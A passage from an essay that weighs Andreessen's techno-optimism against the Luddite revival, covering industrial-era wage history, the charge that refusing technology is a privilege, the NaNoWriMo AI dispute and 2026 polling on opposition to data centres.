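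This is a good answer to anyone who denies that technology made the world richer, but Karpf (2023) does not deny it. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, he objects to the idea that people can only speed technology up or slow it down. "Technology isn't a dial," he writes. AI will develop differently if the biggest profits are in weapons than if they are in laboratory science. A government could also accelerate and regulate at once, by paying for more chip factories while requiring audits of the systems its own agencies buy.

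Karpf also calls Andreessen's optimism "a shield", because it lets investors ask the public to judge them by their ambitions rather than their results. Andreessen's firm had promoted cryptocurrency ventures, and Karpf says small investors lost their life savings on such schemes. He concludes that "we should all be Luddites today", meaning that the public should have a say in decisions now left to investors.

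Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry, makes a similar argument more angrily. Marx says that bosses at companies like Amazon and Uber used digital technology against their workers in the 2010s, while productivity grew at its slowest rate in decades. Marx thinks Andreessen asks for faith because the results are poor, and that the answer is a new Luddite movement. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and compared the text to a creed.

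Andreessen's financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it does not refute them, just as resentment does not refute his critics' claims. The stronger objection is about democratic control. Andreessen says techno-optimism is "not a political philosophy", but a programme that treats regulation and central planning as enemies is plainly political. Meyer (2023) made this point the day after the manifesto came out, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

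Yglesias objects that technology's enormous overall benefit to humanity does not mean that each new technology is beneficial. Fentanyl producers have become far more productive in recent years, and he doubts that even the most committed techno-optimist is pleased. He applies the same reasoning to nuclear power, where he wants much less regulation than America has, but still some.

In *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (2023), the economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the spirit of the manifesto and set out his own version, in which good policy has to keep innovation going and make sure that people benefit from it. Karpf found the argument largely unpersuasive. He accepted that research funding can produce more inventions and that good policies can help technology improve the world, but he called this "little more than a framing exercise", because a pessimist could say the same things. He thought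 these beliefs made Smith a pragmatist like himself and put Smith at odds with the manifesto, which Karpf believed was meant to shield investors from democratic accountability. Karpf's test case was Cruise, a driverless-car company that California had just ordered off the road. One of its cars had hit a pedestrian and kept driving for 20 feet, and Karpf said the company had lied to regulators about it. He expected Andreessen to blame the state for the delay, and Smith to want penalties that would make other companies more careful.

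Despite the insults, the critics and the moderate optimists have similar views on public research funding. Pethokoukis wants the government to fund research that businesses neglect, and Karpf wants to quintuple the National Science Foundation's budget. They disagree more about how far elected governments should steer what companies build. Andreessen would reply that such steering is unnecessary because the market already turns new technology into higher wages.

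### Three hundred years of wages

Andreessen claims that a market pays workers according to their marginal productivity, the value one more worker would add. He argues that technology raises productivity and so "drives wages up, not down", and he says "300 years of history" prove it.

The best-known test of this claim is early industrial Britain. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living. For decades output per worker grew much faster than wages, and the gains went mostly to the owners of capital. Allen named this pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, made the same comparison for the early period with newer data. The last column of the table divides the growth in wages by the growth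 in output per worker. On Allen's figures for 1780–1840, 1.12 divided by 1.46 is 0.77, so wages fell 23 percent relative to output per worker.

| Period and source | Output per worker | Real wage | Pay relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840, Allen | +46% | +12% | −23% |
| 1780–1840, Crafts | +38% | +21% | −13% |
| 1840–1900, Allen | +90% | +123% | +17% |

Andreessen is right about the period as a whole. By Allen's figures, the average wage in 1900 bought about two and a half times as much as in 1780, and wages grew faster than output after 1840. Allen also thinks the pause in wage growth helped make the later gains possible. New machines raised the rate of profit from about 10 percent to over 20 percent, and owners invested part of those profits. By mid-century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

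The Luddites, however, lived in the first half of the period. Between 1800 and 1830, output per worker rose by about a fifth, but the average real wage did not rise. A knitter aged 20 in 1800 would have been 50 before average pay began to improve. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, another of Andreessen's patron saints, and colleagues have written that by many estimates wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to catch up.

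Crafts makes the pause in wage growth look milder. He finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed, because the growing share going to profits came from landlords. Workers still fell behind as consumers, since the cotton goods they made were getting cheaper faster than the things they bought. Crafts also stresses that technology was improving slowly, with steam power adding almost nothing to productivity before 1830. Meanwhile, the population was growing at a rate that would have cut wages sharply in earlier centuries. This helps the accelerationists' case by suggesting that wages stagnated partly for lack of technological progress.

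An average also hides what happened to particular trades. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, contrast two stages of the cotton industry. The mechanization of spinning fits Andreessen's account of how technology works. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300. Cheap yarn then created so much work for handloom weavers that many former spinners took up weaving, and after riots in 1779 workers stopped trying to keep spinning machines out.

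When weaving mechanized, nothing similar rescued the weavers. Their real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, and Crafts reports that by 1830 their weekly money wage was back to its 1770 level. The power loom was probably not the only cause. There were still 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, up from 37,000 in 1780, so they were also competing with one another. By 1850 only 43,000 were left.

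Acemoglu and Johnson explain the difference by distinguishing average output per worker from marginal productivity, the output one more worker would add. Andreessen omits this distinction. Technology can raise average output without raising marginal productivity, which sets wages. For example, a workshop might have ten weavers who each make 10 yards of cloth a day. If the owner installs power looms and two people minding them make 400 yards a day, average output rises from 10 yards to 200. But if a third minder would add nothing, the owner has no reason to bid up wages to hire one. Pay rises if lower prices expand the trade enough, if other industries hire, or if new technology creates new tasks for people. Such tasks were not widespread in Britain until after about 1850.

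Acemoglu and Johnson also think workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Workers' lack of power is the historical evidence that most helps the Luddite revival, though it is harder to measure than wages. Andreessen relies on David Ricardo's theory of trade to argue there will always be enough jobs, but Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told Parliament that it did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book to correct himself, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor".

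American workers received 53.0 percent of output as income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest share since its series began in 1947. The decline has been under way for decades, so AI cannot explain most of it. GDN Online attributes it mainly to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, with automation and possibly AI as more recent causes. Wages can still rise while workers' share falls, if profits rise faster. But output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, and Andreessen's theory does not explain why workers should be getting a smaller share of that output.

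## The charge that refusing technology is a privilege

If new technology is what makes people richer, as Andreessen argues, anyone who blocks it may be hurting people who need the money more. C. P. Snow made this charge in *The Two Cultures*, his 1959 Cambridge lecture on the gulf between scientists and literary people. "Intellectuals, in particular literary intellectuals, are natural Luddites," he said. He thought they had never tried to understand the Industrial Revolution, and that writers such as Ruskin and Thoreau had responded to it with little more than "screams of horror".

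Snow called industrialisation "the only hope of the poor". His evidence was that wherever poor people had the chance, they left the land for the factories as fast as the factories could take them. He also described his grandfather, who left school at ten and never rose above maintenance foreman in a tram depot. This disappointed his grandfather, who still felt he had done well compared with his own grandfather, a farm labourer who probably could not read. Snow said he could respect someone who chose to live like Thoreau and accepted hunger, dead children and a life twenty years shorter, but he had no respect for anyone who tried to impose that life on people who were not free to choose.

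The privilege charge is a strong argument against anti-civilisation neo-Luddites such as Sale, because ending industry would hurt the poorest people first. It is much weaker against someone who accepts the factory but disputes the terms of work there, as most of the Nottingham knitters did.

The novelist Thomas Pynchon took up that difference in his 1984 *New York Times Book Review* essay, *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?* Like Sadowski after him, Pynchon noted that the machines were not new. He argued that the knitters were angry because the machines increasingly belonged to men who did no work themselves, and because each machine could replace a certain number of people. Verhaert recalls in *Is het oké om een luddiet te zijn?* that by the 1980s people were using "Luddite" for anyone with doubts about technology, especially nuclear technology. Pynchon thought these doubters faced generals and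 corporate executives far more powerful than any mill owner.

Pynchon's essay corrects Snow about who the Luddites were, but it does not answer his point that factories eventually made poor people better off. The historian E. P. Thompson offers a better reply in his account of the Luddites' demands, which Verhaert cites. The demands included a legal minimum wage, the right to form unions, and a duty on employers to find work for skilled men whom machines had displaced. People who demanded these things wanted a share of what industry produced.

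### Luxury beliefs and the NaNoWriMo dispute

In 2019 the writer Rob Henderson popularised the term "luxury belief" for an opinion that brings status to well-off people while harming poorer ones. Andreessen's manifesto lists "luxury beliefs" among its enemies, in a passage about credentialed experts who never suffer the consequences of their theories.

NaNoWriMo, an American non-profit that challenged people to write a novel every November, made a similar argument from the political left. In September 2024 it declared that categorical condemnation of AI "has classist and ableist undertones". It argued that some writers cannot afford to hire help, and that some have disabilities that make parts of the work harder. A chatbot could give these writers help that a richer author would buy from an editor.

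The reaction was hostile. The novelist Daniel José Older resigned from NaNoWriMo's writers' board, and Ellipsus, a writing software company, withdrew its sponsorship. Disabled writers objected to the suggestion that they needed AI to write. Others pointed out that AI companies had trained their models on authors' books without permission, and that most authors earn little. NaNoWriMo then added that it was troubled by some abuses of AI, but it still opposed condemning AI as a whole.

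Both sides had a point about money, since the same chatbot can help a poor writer finish a book and lower what another poor writer earns from copywriting. NaNoWriMo showed that refusing AI puts some people at a disadvantage, but not that the people refusing were privileged. Several of its angriest critics belonged to the groups it was trying to defend.

President Trump made a blunter version of the charge in a post on 31 August 2026, which Willis (2026) reproduced in *Trump rages that angry towns defying his key priority will wind up*. Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". Those that accept them, he wrote, would get "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". Trump was warning towns that they would make themselves poor, whereas Snow accused comfortable intellectuals of keeping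 other people poor.

People who call resistance to technology a privilege usually conflate three claims: that its opponents are well off, that only well-off people can refuse it without hardship, and that the poor would suffer if the opponents won. Each of these could be true without the others.

### Whether opponents are well off

The revivalists answer that the first Luddites were workers, and often hungry. The charge of privilege fits some of the revivalists themselves better, since Merchant is a journalist and Mueller and Sadowski are scholars, but their jobs are little evidence of whether the public agrees with them.

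Better-off Americans tend to like AI more. Navigator Research, a polling group, found that 49 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably, and that people with degrees, white-collar jobs and higher incomes were among the most favourable. Poll findings on age are mixed. Navigator found younger Americans generally more positive, but *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that adults under 30 are now the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) links the growing worry among the young to jobs. Overall, 52 percent of adults are more concerned than excited about AI, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*.

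Opposition to data centres is broader still. In August 2026 the news site Heatmap asked 2,045 registered voters whether they would support or oppose a data centre near their home. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that 75 percent were opposed, up from 42 percent a year earlier, and that opposition rose across income groups, ages and parties. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that a Gallup poll in May found seven in ten opposed, with 48 percent strongly opposed.

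The exact level of opposition depends on the poll. A July survey for Politico, covered in Parks's *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (2026), found only 41 percent opposed to a data centre within three miles. Heatmap's *The No. 1 Reason Americans Would Support a Data Center* (2026) reports that support had recovered slightly by October, though more than 70 percent were still opposed.

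Polling on education does not fit the critics' charge either. The Rainey Center, a think tank that favours building data centres, polled 1,010 registered voters in May and reported in *Data Centers* (2026) that 36 percent of college-educated voters viewed the facilities favourably, compared with 24 percent of voters without a degree. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) found no correlation between education and support, and describes scepticism even in struggling towns where developers are converting closed paper mills and smelters.

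Some findings favour the critics. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found that about 65 percent opposed a local data centre. The researchers then asked everyone who did not already support one how large a one-time tax rebate would change their mind. The median answer was $10,000 in households earning under $75,000 a year, $25,000 in the middle group and $50,000 in households earning over $150,000. Part of this gap must exist because $10,000 means less to a rich household. But it suggests that poorer opponents would take a deal that richer ones would turn down, so a flat ban might suit the rich better. It also suggests that many poorer people object to getting too little in return, which is close to the revivalists' complaint.

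The critics can also point to poorer countries. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), found that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies, as Snow would have predicted. However, the survey was online, so it missed people without internet access, who are often the poorest, and people who trust AI may still not want a data centre nearby. Wealth alone cannot explain the opposition to data centres. Many countries are rich, but Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a set of slides for a pro-technology think tank, calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment".

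### Who can afford to refuse

Critics are right that much private abstention is possible only for comfortable people. Kelly noticed that Sale denounced industrial civilisation from a Manhattan brownstone. A student can give up a smartphone more easily than a delivery driver who gets jobs through an app. A successful novelist can refuse AI more safely than a translator whose agency has already switched to it.

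The revivalists can accept all of this, because it supports the collective limits they want. If one screenwriter refuses to work with AI, a studio can hire another. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike stopped studios from requiring any writer to use AI, including newcomers who could not have risked refusing alone. The students who wanted everyone to leave Instagram together were in a similar position.

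A household also cannot opt out of a data centre's effect on the electricity grid. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data centre. Those who live farther away can still be affected, because electricity customers share the cost of the grid over a wide area. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects that regulators approved in 2024 across seven states solely to connect private data centres. According to NationofChange, these cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95 percent of that went into charges that all retail customers pay.

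Collective limits can still bind people who don't want them. A town's ban on data centres applies to both an unemployed electrician and a retired lawyer, and the majority may give the electrician's interests too little weight. Snow's objection to imposing a choice on others therefore applies to voters as well as intellectuals. A vote at least gives the electrician a say, which the knitters of 1811 did not have.

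### Who would pay if the opponents won

In Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026), Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, compares data centres to highways and warns that blocking them would leave America with "less investment, fewer opportunities". Many voters see some merit in this argument. Heatmap found that tax revenue was the most popular reason to support a data centre, and respondents also liked the prospect of lower property taxes and better sewers.

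The best evidence that some workers would lose from refusing technology comes from local meetings. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* collects 10,202 public comments from 2026, in which union workers were the only group that mostly supported data centres. People who comment at meetings are not a representative sample, but these workers' support complicates the revivalists' case, because revivalists look to unions to resist technology on workers' behalf. Building workers want the construction jobs, even though other workers fear the AI that the data centres will run.

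How much everyone else gains depends on the deal. Good Jobs First, which tracks state subsidies, cites estimates that data-centre tax breaks cost Georgia $2.5 billion in one year and Virginia $1.6 billion. These figures overstate the loss if some facilities would not have come without them, but they make Trump's promise of "far lower taxes" look doubtful. Higher electricity bills are also hardest on poor households, which spend a larger share of their income on power.

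A government can set conditions on a technology without banning it. In August, Representative Josh Riley of New York introduced a bill to make data-centre companies pay for the grid upgrades they need. The companies had voluntarily pledged in March to cover the cost of new power generation. In the Rainey Center poll, 61 percent of voters wanted Congress to make that pledge binding, and 66 percent wanted companies to sign community-benefit agreements before construction. These conditions are closer to the revivalists' programme than to Sale's.

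More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centres, by Heatmap's count, and an Oklahoma bill would stop new construction until November 2029. If enough places do this, they will harm people who had no vote in any of them, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI could help to find. Snow's argument is strongest against such widespread refusal, though a single town's refusal may only move a data centre elsewhere.

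### Messaging, misinformation and China

Technology companies and their allies have often blamed the opposition on poor communication. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, wrote in a post that "we gotta figure out a new narrative on this data center thing" (quoted in Wilkins, *Panicking Tech Execs Try to Pivot Message on AI Data Centers*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Silicon Valley's pitch for AI had missed the mark, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers* (2026).

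The Rainey Center goes further and says the opposition rests on "misinformation that crumbles when voters get the facts". Its pollsters told voters that many modern data centres reuse the same cooling water for up to ten years. Afterwards 37 percent said they were more supportive and 6 percent less so, a net shift of 31 points. But opponents who became more supportive may still be opposed, and the pollsters didn't present the counter-arguments voters would hear in a real campaign.

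People who have heard more about data centres are also more hostile to them. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026), a January survey of 8,512 adults, 67 percent of those who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. The first group may have read mostly hostile coverage, but companies can't assume that more information will win people over. The survey also gives some support to the critics' argument about class, because graduates and people with high incomes were more likely to have heard a lot. Kennedy's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that by August half of all adults thought data centres were bad for energy costs, up from 38 percent in January.

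Others suspect foreign influence. Trump wrote that China "could not be happier" with the movement. Power 107's *Poll* cites a report by the American Energy Institute alleging that foreign billionaires had given more than $39 million to the movement against AI data centres. Even if this is accurate, it does not show that the money changed the minds of most of the country in a year.

Merchant rejects both explanations. In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (2026), he says that companies responded to protests in the spring by expressing regret about their messaging, changed almost nothing about their business, and soon called the movement a Chinese-funded "psy-op". He believes that people understand what the industry is doing and dislike it.

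An experiment at the University of Virginia gives him some support. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) compared reactions to data centres, warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants, and concluded that people judge the other facilities on their merits but judge data centres by their opinion of the AI industry. Cole's *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (2026) attributes the opposition to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government. If that is right, advertising by those companies is unlikely to reduce the opposition much.

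Other evidence suggests that Merchant overstates how much the movement is about AI. Four in five of the comments that American Sentiment collected do not mention AI, and water was the most common concern. That may be because speakers at planning meetings choose arguments that planners can act on. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centres had risen 12 points since March while Americans' expectations of AI had hardly changed. Distrust of AI may explain why people dislike data centres more than warehouses, but it does not explain why opposition grew so quickly.
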